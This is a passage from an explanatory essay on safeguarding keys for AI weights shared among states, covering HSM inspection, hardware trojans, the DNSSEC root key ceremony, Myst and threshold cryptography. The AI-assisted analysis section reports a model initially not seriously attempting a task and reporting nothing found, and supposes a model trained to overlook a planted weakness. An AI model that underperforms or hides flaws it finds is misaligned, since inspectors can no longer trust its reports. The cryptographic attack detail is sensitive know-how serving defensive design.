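The saboteur has a 28% chance of escaping notice, but also needs the partners to use a rigged module. If the five modules the inspectors open are all sound, four of the remaining 15 are rigged, so a randomly chosen one has a 4/15 chance of being rigged. The saboteur therefore succeeds about 7.5% of the time. Rigging three modules instead of four gives the best odds, but raises the chance of success only to 8%, with a 60% chance of being caught. The saboteur's odds improve if the partners use several modules and a single rigged one is enough to leak the key.

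These figures hold only if the draw is fair. The maker must deliver all the modules before anyone chooses, and the partners must keep them sealed and watched until then, or someone could swap the chosen module. New firmware could also undo the result, so the partners must control updates.

Random selection works best against a maker that has altered a few units. If the weakness is part of the design, all 20 modules contain it, and comparing them won't reveal it. Every device that used Dual_EC with NSA's constants, for example, had the same two points. To find such a weakness, the inspectors need to understand the design itself and recognise a rigged chip when they open one.

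### What a microscope can and cannot find

A chip consists of transistors in a layer of silicon, with many layers of metal wiring above them. To check a chip, a laboratory destroys it by removing the layers one at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the photographs with the design.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to sabotage a chip without changing its wiring or the visible shapes of its transistors. Manufacturers dope silicon with small amounts of other elements to control how each region conducts electricity. By changing the doping of a few transistors, a manufacturer can make part of a circuit always output 0 or always output 1, while the circuit still looks correct under an ordinary microscope.

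The researchers applied this in theory to the random number generator in Intel's processors, using Intel's published description. The generator encrypts a changing 128-bit number with a changing key. Their alteration fixed the key and all but n bits of the number at values known to the attacker, who could choose n. With n = 32, the output still passed the standard statistical tests, but the attacker needed to try only 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities, or about four seconds' work at a billion a second.

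Intel's generator also tests itself by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Because the checksum is so short, an attacker can try different fixed values in a simulation until one produces the expected checksum, so that the rigged chip passes the self-test. Owners could still look for repeats, which should appear after about 82,000 outputs when n is 32. A larger n would make repeats rarer and the attack slower.

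A year later, other researchers showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that changes in doping can be seen if a laboratory strips the chip to the right layer and photographs it with an electron or ion beam. Regions with different doping then appear lighter or darker. Inspectors can find this kind of sabotage, but they have to look for it specifically, at extra cost.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well inspectors find visible changes to chips. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, one group made 40 small alterations to the design files of four real chips, as a practical substitute for manufacturing rigged ones. Another group looked for mismatches between the files and photographs of the chips, and found 37 of the 40 alterations.

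The researchers found every change in the three chips made with older manufacturing processes (90, 65 and 40 nanometres). The three changes they missed were all in the newest chip, at 28 nanometres, where the structures are smaller and harder to photograph clearly. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a digital circuit, but a few experts could check that many by hand.

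This is encouraging for an HSM, because many security chips use the older processes. But the inspectors had the complete design files and could assume that the original design was honest. A maker that wanted to help its own government could refuse to release the files, or supply files that already contained a back door. The experiment also did not include hidden changes in doping. Opening more modules would not necessarily compensate for a weak method, since a change that the inspectors cannot see in one chip will probably be just as hard to see in the next.

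Inspectors can make a rougher check without destroying the module. Silicon lets some infrared light through, and the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has used this to photograph suitably packaged chips from behind while they are still on the circuit board. The pictures show large blocks of circuitry but not individual transistors. They could reveal a substituted chip or a large added circuit in the module the partners intend to use, but not a change like the one Becker and colleagues described.

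### Open designs

Partners could avoid arguing over access to secret design files by choosing a public design. CrypTech, a project that engineers started after the Snowden disclosures of 2013, developed an HSM with a circuit board, software and cryptographic logic that anyone can inspect. The HSM runs much of that logic on a field-programmable gate array, a general-purpose chip that the owner configures after buying it. Because the chip's maker does not know in advance which part will generate keys, targeted sabotage is harder. The HSM gets some of its randomness from a noise circuit made of ordinary separate components, so an owner can measure it with instruments.

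The programmable chip came from Xilinx, an American company, and it needs Xilinx's closed software to turn the public design into a configuration. A determined supplier could put a back door in the chip or the software. CrypTech reduces the number of places where a maker could hide one, but it remained a small project with far less money than commercial HSM makers.

OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, has much stronger industrial support. Google announced it in 2019 with several partners, including the non-profit company lowRISC in Cambridge, England, and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures a chip based on the design. Outsiders can read the digital design, its tests and much of its firmware, and can propose fixes.

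Some parts of the manufactured chip are still secret, including the analogue circuits and the chip factory's proprietary details. One of the secret circuits produces the raw noise from which the chip makes its random numbers, and a saboteur who wanted keys would probably target it. Partners also cannot tell from the public design whether the factory followed it. They would need the final layout files to make the kind of comparison that Puschner and colleagues made.

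Open designs help most with weaknesses that the maker builds into every unit, which random selection of units cannot catch. Members can hire their own experts to examine the designs without the supplying state's permission. But somebody has to examine them and act on the findings, and publication has not guaranteed that in the past. Companies kept using Dual_EC, a published standard, for years after a public warning about it.

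### AI-assisted analysis

AI could reduce the shortage of experts. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found an improved attack in 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

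The other attack is on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic and would be a natural choice for encrypting AI weights. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though it is still far too slow to carry out. Neither of the two results affects any system in use, and each cost about $100,000 in computing.

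At that price, any state in an AI partnership could afford to have a model examine the algorithms in a shared HSM. The method seems well suited to finding weaknesses like those in Crypto AG's machines, which few customers had the mathematicians to detect. Models can also read source code, and Anthropic says Mythos had already found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. None of this involved examining a physical chip, so it would not replace microscopes or random selection.

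People still have to check the results. Mythos took a week to find the attack on AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to confirm because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret. At first Claude would not seriously attempt the AES problem, and reported that it found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". It made progress only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. An inspector who accepted the first answer would have wrongly concluded that the best known attack could not be improved.

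The model may also come from the state that supplied the HSM. Anthropic is an American company, and it gave the American government and industry partners advance copies of its findings. A partner that used its models to inspect an American module might be sending its questions and discoveries to a company under American jurisdiction. The partner could also lose access at a critical moment, as foreign users did in June 2026. A government might persuade or compel a developer to train a model to overlook a particular weakness. No public evidence suggests this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect. Inspectors could plant flaws to test the model's general competence, but a model trained to ignore one secret weakness could still find all of them.

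Partners can reduce this risk by giving the same design to models from several countries, including at least one they run on their own computers. They do not have to trust a model that reports a flaw, because they can test the attack themselves. If no model finds a flaw, that result is only as reliable as the best model the supplying state has not influenced. The supplying state may also have stronger models that it has not shared, and it could use them to check that its partners' models would miss a planted weakness.

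## The internet's root key: a multinational ceremony on one maker's device

Partners who cannot fully inspect an HSM can still watch how people use it. The best-known example is the internet's root key, which volunteers from many countries have helped to guard and operate since 2010, on camera and with published records.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It originally gave computers no reliable way to recognise a forged answer, which could send a bank's customers to a thief's website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The operator of .org signs for example.org, and signatures in the root zone, the list of all top-level domains, authenticate the operator of .org. This chain starts from one key, which Arends (2026) calls the system's "single trust anchor" in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*. Computers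 that check DNSSEC signatures store the public half of this key, so every country that uses the system has to trust whoever holds the private half. CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* puts the rate of checking at 53% across Africa and nearly 98% in Ghana.

ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the private half through its IANA operation. The American company Verisign signs the root zone every day with a second key. The root key signs only that second key, for three months at a time, so IANA can leave the root key offline in a safe for most of the year.

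### Inside a ceremony

IANA keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes two safes at each site, one for the HSMs and one for the cards that activate them. Different employees know the two combinations. The card safe contains deposit boxes, and each box needs two keys to open. ICANN's ceremony administrator has one, and a volunteer called a crypto officer has the other.

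Each site has seven crypto officers, none of whom may work for ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires cards from three of the seven to activate the HSM. Seven more volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups. They usually keep their shares in a bank near home, and any five of them can restore the key. The first seven of these volunteers, chosen in 2010, came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States.

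Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer, became a candidate in 2018, passed a background check and took part in his first ceremony in 2022. A ceremony in April 2023 involved 19 people and lasted three and a half hours.

An ordinary ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. Staff take the HSM and the cards out of the safes. Participants compare the serial numbers on the HSM and the tamper-evident bags with earlier records.
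2. The administrator starts an offline laptop from a published system image, after the participants have checked the image's hash.
3. Three officers provide their cards, and the administrator activates the HSM.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's signing request. The laptop shows the request's hash as a list of words, which a Verisign representative reads aloud, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
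5. The HSM signs a set of keys for each of nine ten-day periods. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so the periods overlap.
6. Staff switch off the HSM, seal everything in new numbered bags and return it to the safes.

By one staff estimate, about 80% of the time goes on showing that nobody has interfered with the equipment since the last ceremony.

Anyone can watch the ceremonies online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the record of the 12 August ceremony in El Segundo, includes the script with handwritten notes, footage from three cameras, the laptop's system image and its hash, and logs from the laptop and the HSM.

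The officers have less power than the three-of-seven rule suggests. They take home the key to a deposit box, but the cards stay in ICANN's building. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. A locksmith could get the cards without the officers, although the cameras and bags should make this obvious. During the COVID-19 pandemic the officers attended remotely, so somebody on site must have opened their boxes. States that wanted a real veto over an AI model's key would have to keep their cards or key shares at home.

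### What the witnesses can check

| What witnesses want to know | How they can check | What they still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the right people take part? | Attendance, cameras and signed scripts | That the officers are independent |
| Is this the HSM from the last ceremony? | Serial numbers and sealed bags | What the maker put in it before delivery |
| Is the laptop running the published software? | The hash of the system image | The HSM maker's library, which is part of the image |
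| Did the HSM sign the right data? | The public key verifies every signature | Nothing important |
| Is the new private key unpredictable and unique? | They cannot | The HSM's random number generator and firmware |

The last row matters most when IANA makes a new root key. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025), a program with public source code sends a request to the HSM through the maker's library. The HSM creates the key internally and returns a fingerprint of the public half, which the administrator announces to the witnesses. The witnesses can confirm that everyone in the room, and later everyone on the internet, has the same public key, but they cannot see how the HSM generated the private key.

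Keeping the HSM offline does not protect against a rigged key generator. The root key is an RSA key, and a maker that had limited the generator to a few billion pairs of primes could try them all until one matched the published key, without access to the device. Outsiders can test the public key for known faults, such as the pattern in Infineon's primes, but not for a fault that only the maker knows about. There is no evidence that either of IANA's suppliers has rigged its generator.

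It would be harder for a rigged HSM to leak a sound key. The root zone uses a form of RSA in which each message has only one valid signature, so the HSM cannot hide extra bits in the signature. IANA would lose that protection if it switched to ECDSA, which its new HSMs also support, because standard ECDSA uses a new random number for every signature. A system for decrypting AI weights would need similarly careful design, and its output is far larger and goes to online machines.

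The new HSM can also calculate a fingerprint of its firmware, settings and memory before it goes into storage. If the device was sound to begin with, a match at the next ceremony shows that it has not changed since, but a rigged device could fake the match.

### The maker leaves the business

Until 2024, IANA made and kept its root keys on one line of HSMs, the Keyper. It had picked the Keyper because no other suitable device had FIPS 140-2 certification at Level 4, the highest. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (13 April 2023) announced that the maker was ending production and leaving the business, with no successor product. The Keyper could not export a private key to another company's HSM, so IANA could not change supplier without changing the root key.

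The timing was awkward, because IANA had announced a month earlier that it would make a new root key. It made the key on a Keyper on 27 April but never used it. IANA also bought spare Keypers, which could have kept the old system running for years, though without the maker's support.

According to its *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), IANA tested two HSMs as possible successors, one from the German company Utimaco and the Luna USB HSM 7 from Thales, a French company partly owned by the French state. IANA found both suitable and chose the Luna because it has a built-in screen and backs up keys to a dedicated second HSM.

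The Luna was a candidate for Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3 standard, not Level 4. A Level 4 HSM erases its keys if someone breaks into it, even without external power. That requires a long-life battery, which can fail. A Luna stored in a safe cannot erase its keys. IANA accepted Level 3 because it would replace the root key if intruders reached either kind of HSM. Replacing a key after a break-in would be too late to protect AI weights.

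The Luna did not yet have its certificate in February 2024. IANA decided to generate the key anyway, assuming the certificate would arrive before the key came into use, and considered the risk low "given the vendor's reputation". IANA's 2025 policy accepts HSMs that are still under review.

Verisign had also used Keypers and was moving to Thales. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) gives 1 July 2025 as the date Verisign would start signing the root zone with a Thales HSM. A flaw in Thales's products could now affect both of the root zone's keys. A mailing list member asked whether IANA would face the same trouble each time a product became obsolete. Aaron Foley of IANA replied that Thales was a large company likely to stay in the market, that its cards worked with several generations of HSM, and that IANA could reuse its plan for changing supplier. His reply did not address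 the risk that Thales makes a flawed HSM.

### The new key comes into use

IANA planned to create the new key, KSK-2024, in Culpeper around the ceremony that Foley (2024) announced for 25 and 26 April 2024. The Luna creates its sets of cards in one sequence when it is first set up, so IANA planned for all seven Culpeper officers and all seven recovery holders to attend in person. It would then carry backups to El Segundo and load them onto the HSMs there.

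The new public key first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Computers that update automatically watch a new key for 30 days before trusting it. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the DNS servers that report such data had adopted the new key. Others needed their owners' attention. Branscombe (2026) warned in *Key change* that AI-written software with its own DNS settings might fail.

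At the August ceremony, IANA signed the keys needed for the change and prepared alternative sets in case it had to delay or reverse it. The change, the second in the root key's history after one in 2018, took place on schedule on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 universal time. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected. It intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and then destroy it.

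Changing the key took three and a half years from the Keyper announcement, mostly because IANA gave the whole internet time to prepare. AI partners could change supplier much faster, because only their own data centres would have to adapt. They could decrypt the weights with the old HSM and encrypt them again with a key from a new one. They would also have to destroy the old key, which could still decrypt any old copies.

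### Signing in public, decrypting in secret

A stolen copy of the root key is less useful because the key signs public data. A thief could sign false records that direct people to the wrong websites, but would have to send those records to the victims. IANA publishes the signatures it makes, so a signature that does not match them is proof of misuse, though a narrow attack might go unnoticed.

A stolen decryption key leaves no such evidence, because a state can use it on its own computers and its partners receive nothing they could examine.

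The root key can also be replaced. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) calls for a temporary key within 48 hours if someone steals the root key or IANA loses it. IANA would give operators at least 30 days' notice before relying on the new key, and it must revoke a stolen key. If the key is lost, Verisign should still have at least 33 days of signatures made in advance. Revocation requires a signature from the old key, so IANA could not revoke a lost key, and many operators would have to install its successor by hand. This would be disruptive, but the names and addresses in the DNS would remain intact.

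A replacement key would help AI partners much less, because it could not restore weights encrypted with a lost key or recall copies exposed by a leaked one. A ceremony like IANA's would help them prevent theft by people in the room, but it would do little about a weakness built into the HSM.

### Two sites in one country

In 2007, before the root key existed, foreign registries were uneasy about reports that the Department of Homeland Security wanted the American government to hold it. At the time, ICANN ran the root under a contract with the Commerce Department, which approved every change. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, the European Commission called for a timetable to make these functions more international. Russia and China had long wanted governments to have a larger role. The United States let the contract expire in October 2016.

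ICANN is still subject to American law, and both sites are still in the United States. Russia passed a law in 2019 to create a national DNS that could work if the country were cut off. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root, and ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral. Governments seem to have argued mainly about who controls the root zone's contents, and much less about where the safes are or who makes the HSMs.

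The recovery shares held abroad give other countries only limited protection. Five holders could restore the key that protects the backups, but the backups are in Culpeper and El Segundo. If the American government seized both sites, the holders would have nothing to decrypt. Network operators elsewhere could still agree on a new root key and install it, because they decide which key their own computers trust. States that share AI weights would have no such fallback unless they held the encrypted weights, enough key shares, and a device that could use them outside the supplying state.

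## Myst: generating a key from devices that may be rigged

Witnesses at a root-key ceremony cannot see how the HSM creates the private key, so they have to trust its maker. Partners in an AI project could instead create their key jointly on devices from several makers, combining the devices' random numbers so that the result is unpredictable if at least one device is sound. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a working module of this kind, called Myst.

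### A module made of 120 smart cards

Myst's circuit board holds 120 commercially available smart cards in 40 groups of three. The cards in a group come from different manufacturers but run the same small program. Each card has its own random number generator and is tamper-resistant to FIPS 140-2 Level 4. A programmable chip passes messages between the cards. An ordinary computer, the host, sends requests to the cards and combines their answers.

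The design assumes that at least one of the three cards in each group is sound, but nobody has to know which one. An attacker may control the other two and the chip that passes the messages. Even if all three cards are rigged, the key stays secret as long as the attackers behind them do not all work together.

Mavroudis and colleagues trust the people who write the cards' program and the operator who chooses the cards and sets up the module. An AI partnership would have no neutral operator, so each member would have to check the program and the setup for itself.

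### Adding up random numbers

Myst creates a pair of elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a secret number x, and the public key is the point xG, where G is a base point that everyone uses. A group of three cards proceeds as follows:

1. Each card picks a random number x<sub>i</sub> and calculates the point Y<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>G.
2. Each card sends the others a hash of its point.
3. Once the cards have all the hashes, they send one another the points.
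4. Each card checks every point against the earlier hash and stops if one does not match.
5. The cards add the points to get the public key, Y = Y<sub>1</sub> + Y<sub>2</sub> + Y<sub>3</sub>.

The private key x is the remainder when x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> is divided by n, the number of different multiples of G. No card holds x, because each holds only its own part of the sum.

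Suppose only the first card is sound, and the other two contribute a total of s. For any private key x, exactly one choice of x<sub>1</sub> produces it, namely x − s. The sound card is equally likely to pick any of the n possible numbers, so every key has probability 1/n, whatever s is. If one of the other cards had a generator with only 40 bits of entropy, like the one in the five-state example, it would therefore not weaken the key.

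This argument fails if a rigged card can choose its contribution after seeing the others, so the cards exchange hashes first. Without the hashes, the last card could choose the key. On the small curve used to explain Dual_EC, with G = (5, 1) and n = 19, suppose the first two cards pick 4 and 9 and send the points (3, 1) and (7, 6). The third card's maker wants the private key to be 2, which gives the public key (6, 3). The third card starts with (6, 3), subtracts the two points it received, and sends the result, (13, 7). That point is 8G, and 4 + 9 + 8 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 19.

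The third card did this without having the other cards' numbers. On a full-size curve it would not have the number behind its own point either, so a test decryption would probably fail and expose it. But the maker could already decrypt anything the partners had encrypted with the new public key. With the hash step, the card has to commit to a point before it receives the others, and it cannot later find a different point with the same hash.

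### Using the key without assembling it

Myst decrypts with a method called ElGamal. To encrypt a short secret M, written as a point on the curve, the sender picks a random number r and produces two points:

C<sub>1</sub> = rG and C<sub>2</sub> = M + rY

The host sends C<sub>1</sub> to the cards. Each card checks that the host is authorised, multiplies C<sub>1</sub> by its own part of the key and returns the negative, −x<sub>i</sub>C<sub>1</sub>. The host adds the three answers to C<sub>2</sub>:

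C<sub>2</sub> − (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>)C<sub>1</sub> = M + rxG − xrG = M

The private key never exists in one place, even during decryption. But a rigged card could spoil the result by returning a wrong answer. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest that each card could add a zero-knowledge proof showing that it used the right number without revealing that number.

For AI weights, M would be the ordinary 256-bit key that encrypts the files. The host receives M unencrypted, so anyone who controls the host can copy it and decrypt the weights without using the cards again. Myst protects the long-term key from the cards' makers, but the partners still need a host they all trust.

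Signing works similarly. Each card picks a fresh secret number r<sub>i</sub> and sends the host r<sub>i</sub>G. The host adds these points to get R, then hashes R together with the message to get a number e. Each card returns r<sub>i</sub> − ex<sub>i</sub>, and the host adds these results to get σ. Anyone can check the signature (σ, e) by calculating σG + eY, which should equal R, and confirming that hashing it with the message gives e. If a card used the same r<sub>i</sub> for two messages, an attacker could solve for x<sub>i</sub> from the two results, so Myst's cards number their r<sub>i</sub> values and block reuse.

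The host collects the points r<sub>i</sub>G in advance to save time, which is probably a mistake. The security proof covers only a fixed number of signatures, and its guarantee weakens with each one. In 2020 Benhamouda and colleagues published a fast way to forge signatures in schemes of this type if the attacker can have about 256 requests open at once. Myst's signatures appear to be vulnerable, although its key generation and decryption are not affected. Newer schemes such as FROST prevent the attack by tying each card's random value to the message.

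### Speed, and the risk of a refusal

A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature 517. Adding cards to a group hardly changed either figure, because the cards work at the same time. Key generation is slower because the cards have to exchange hashes and points. Each extra card added about 90 milliseconds, and a group of three took 303 milliseconds longer than a single card. With all 40 groups working at once, Myst performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. AI partners might decrypt the weights only a few times a year, so they could easily accept these speeds. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of cards.

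The more serious drawback is that all three cards must take part in a decryption, so any one of them can block it. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* describes a three-out-of-three scheme with the same weakness. The key stays secret if two devices are compromised, but the scheme stops working if one device does not take part.

Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because a card that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks. They also guard against ordinary breakdowns by copying the key to other groups. Each card splits its x<sub>i</sub> into random pieces that add up to x<sub>i</sub> and sends one piece to each card in the new group. Each new card adds the pieces it receives, and the new cards' totals again add up to x. Copying the key doesn't help against a malicious maker, because every group contains one of that maker's cards and the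 maker could stop them all.

### Joint generation with a threshold

Five states could create a key that any three of them can use, so that a refusal by one or two states would not block its use. The standard method comes from Torben Pedersen, a Danish cryptographer. Each state picks its own random number x<sub>i</sub> and divides it among all five by Shamir's method, using a curve f<sub>i</sub>(z) = x<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>z + b<sub>i</sub>z². It also publishes the points x<sub>i</sub>G, a<sub>i</sub>G and b<sub>i</sub>G. State j can then check the value it received from state i by confirming that f<sub>i</sub>(j)G equals x<sub>i</sub>G + j·a<sub>i</sub>G + j²·b<sub>i</sub>G. Each state adds up the values it received, and the total is its share of the joint key. If a state sends bad values and enough others complain, the group leaves out its contribution.

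In 1999 Rosario Gennaro and three colleagues found that dishonest members could use this last rule to influence the key. They see everyone's x<sub>i</sub>G before the list of contributions is final, so they can calculate the public key with and without one of their own members' contributions. If they prefer the key without it, they get that member disqualified. Suppose they want the public key's last bit to be 0. The first key has a 1/2 chance of ending in 0, and if it doesn't, the second has a 1/2 chance, so their overall chance of success is 3/4.

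The bias is usually harmless in a key. Two dishonest members can choose among at most four public keys, without learning the private key to any of them. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) shows that Pedersen's method is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, the type that Myst uses. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* extends the result to a wider class of "rekeyable" encryption and signature schemes. Roughly, an attacker who could break the biased key in these schemes could also break an unbiased one.

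The bias matters more if the partners use the result as a random draw. In the earlier example of 20 modules, four of them rigged, a fair draw of five modules to open had a 28% chance of missing all the rigged ones. A saboteur who could pick the best of four draws would raise that to 73%. Gennaro and his colleagues designed a protocol that avoids the bias by settling whose contributions count before anyone can see the points.

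Exchanging hashes first, as Myst does, leaves a rigged card less room to bias the key. The card can still wait for the other points, calculate the result and withhold its own point if the result is unfavourable. If the operator then starts again, the card gets another chance. It would need about a million restarts to fix 20 bits of the result, so partners who investigate every failure face little risk. *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* reports that most distributed key generation protocols let a single corrupt party either bias the key or prevent the others from creating one. It also proves that no protocol with only one round of messages can be free of bias.

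### Leaks through random-looking output

A sound key can still leak while a device uses it. In the 1990s the American cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung studied how a maker could use cryptography to steal secrets from its own products, and called the subject kleptography. In one of their attacks, the device contains the maker's public key, V = vG, but not the private number v. The device sets up two encrypted connections. For the first, it picks a random secret c and sends cG. For the second, it uses a hash of cV as the secret instead of picking a new one at random. The maker intercepts cG, multiplies it by v to get v(cG) = cV, and hashes the result to get the second secret.

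Both connections look normal from the outside. Someone who takes the device apart will find V and can prove that the device is rigged, but cannot read its traffic without v. Dual_EC has a similar structure.

A simpler attack works on almost any encryption that involves random choices. The device and its maker share a secret hashing key. To leak one bit, the device encrypts a message and calculates a keyed hash of the result. If the first bit of the hash matches the bit to be leaked, the device sends the encrypted message. Otherwise it encrypts the message again with new random choices. This takes two tries on average, and 256 messages are enough to leak a 256-bit key. If the partners encrypted two terabytes of weights in one-megabyte pieces, they would produce two million such messages.

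In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014), Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proved that essentially every encryption method that relies on fresh randomness and keeps no record of earlier messages is open to this attack, and that users cannot detect it from the output. They also proved that a deterministic method can prevent it. The device numbers its messages in order and uses each number in place of a random value. This prevents the attack if each combination of key, message and number has only one valid encrypted version, because the device then cannot choose between different outputs.

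This proof assumes that the rigged device's output always decrypts correctly. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering pointed out in 2015 that a device could behave perfectly until it received a secret trigger, then send the key in a message that fails to decrypt. Users might take the failure for a transmission error. A deterministic method also doesn't stop leaks through timing or radio signals, or help if the maker could predict the key from the start.

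Another defence puts a relay between the device and the outside world. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the idea in 2015 as a "reverse firewall". With ElGamal encryption, the relay picks its own random number r′ and replaces the device's two points with

C<sub>1</sub> + r′G and C<sub>2</sub> + r′Y

These equal (r + r′)G and M + (r + r′)Y, so they are a valid encryption of the same M with a new random number. This removes anything the device hid in its choice of r. The relay needs only the public key, so the partners do not have to trust it with a secret. They should buy it from a different maker, because a relay that cooperates with the device can pass on the original points unchanged. A relay cannot stop a device from encrypting the wrong message, and it removes timing signals only if it also sends messages at fixed intervals.

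Because Myst cards generate the key jointly, a rigged card can leak only its own x<sub>i</sub>, which is useless without the others. The danger grows when one party can collect several leaks. With a three-of-five key, a state that supplies the devices and already holds one share would need leaks from only two other members' devices. Recent research on rigged parties in threshold protocols found several ways to extract secret shares from a well-known two-party signature scheme.

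### Counting makers as well as members

Suppose five states, A to E, hold shares of a key, and any three together can use it. A, B and C buy their HSMs from the same maker, while D and E each buy from a different one. The treaty requires three governments to agree, but the maker that A, B and C share can collect three shares through its devices and decrypt alone.

The same maker can also lock all five states out of the weights. If a bad update disables its three devices, D and E have two shares between them, one too few. Access would then depend on the other states having backups that work on another maker's hardware.

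| Devices from each maker | Fewest makers that can read the key | Fewest makers that can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

When any t of n members can use a key, a maker that supplies t of the devices can read the key, and one that supplies n − t + 1 can block its use. To prevent both, no maker should supply more devices than the smaller of t − 1 and n − t. For three of five, the limit is two devices. Raising the threshold to four of five would stop the maker with three devices from reading the key, but any maker with two devices could then block it. For the six-of-nine rule in Forethought's plan, the limit is three devices, so the nine members would need at least three makers.

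A limit of two may be impractical if one maker dominates the market. The partners could then design the key so that using it requires devices from at least two makers. The key would be the sum of two secret numbers, u and v. The partners would divide u among the five states so that any three can use it, and v among three makers' devices so that devices from any two makers can use it. Each state would own two devices from different makers. Both would hold the state's share of u, and each would also hold its maker's share of v.

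The dominant maker could then supply one device to every state. If those devices were rigged, the maker could obtain u but only one share of v. If they all failed, each state would still have its other device, and the other two makers' shares would be enough for v. After such a failure, a group of three states could decrypt only if it had devices from both remaining makers. Two makers working together could still read or block the key, and the partners would have ten devices to guard.

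### How independent are the makers?

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the chance that a group of k devices is secure as 1 − p<sup>k</sup>, where p is the chance that any one device is bad. If p is 10%, a group of three fails only 0.1% of the time. This holds only if the failures are independent. If there is also a 1% chance of a problem that affects every device, the risk for three devices rises to about 1.1%, and even ten devices cannot bring it below 1%. NIST makes the same point in general terms, noting that a threshold specifies how many devices an attacker must compromise, but not how hard that is. If the devices all share a flaw, compromising the whole group may be as easy as compromising one.

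Different brands can contain the same chip, as many contained Infineon's, so a partnership that bought three brands might still depend on one chip. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend makers that run their own factories, and name Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Samsung among the suppliers of suitable cards. If one company designed all the chips but different factories made them, Myst protects only against sabotage during manufacture. Separate designers may also use the same design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

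Myst's cards also run the same program and use the same mathematics. An error in the program would affect every card, regardless of manufacturer. Mavroudis and colleagues argue that Myst needs no new certification because it runs proven methods on certified chips, but this seems too optimistic. A proof that a method is secure doesn't rule out errors in the program that implements it. Juniper's certified firewalls, for example, skipped their second random number generator because of a programming error. The prototype also uses the P-256 curve on every card, so anyone who found a practical way to break that curve could calculate the private key from the public one without rigging any cards. Mavroudis and colleagues say the program can easily switch to another curve.

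Governments are probably the hardest common cause to deal with. Two American makers may compete and share no components, but the same government can give orders to both, so the partners should count them as one maker when they apply the limit. Makers in allied countries may not be independent either. Egypt, for example, left Crypto AG for another company that the BND reportedly controlled.

Myst can tolerate rigged cards if their makers do not cooperate, so the best combination for secrecy might include devices from rival countries. An American HSM and a Chinese one might both contain back doors, but the two governments would be unlikely to share the secrets they obtained. Either could still learn to use the other's back door, as the intruder at Juniper did. If the key required both devices, either government could also block its use. The partners would need a threshold low enough to use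 the key without the rival's device, but higher than the number of devices from allied makers.

### Signal's key recovery system

The messaging service Signal uses a mixed-vendor design to help people who lose their phones recover their encryption keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues) describes the system, called Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3). A user chooses a short PIN, and SVR3 divides the material needed to recover the key among three enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a computer meant to hide its contents even from the computer's owner. The enclaves limit the number of guesses, since an attacker could otherwise try every PIN.

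| Enclave technology | Cloud company that runs it |
| --- | --- |
| Intel SGX | Microsoft |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Google |
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon |

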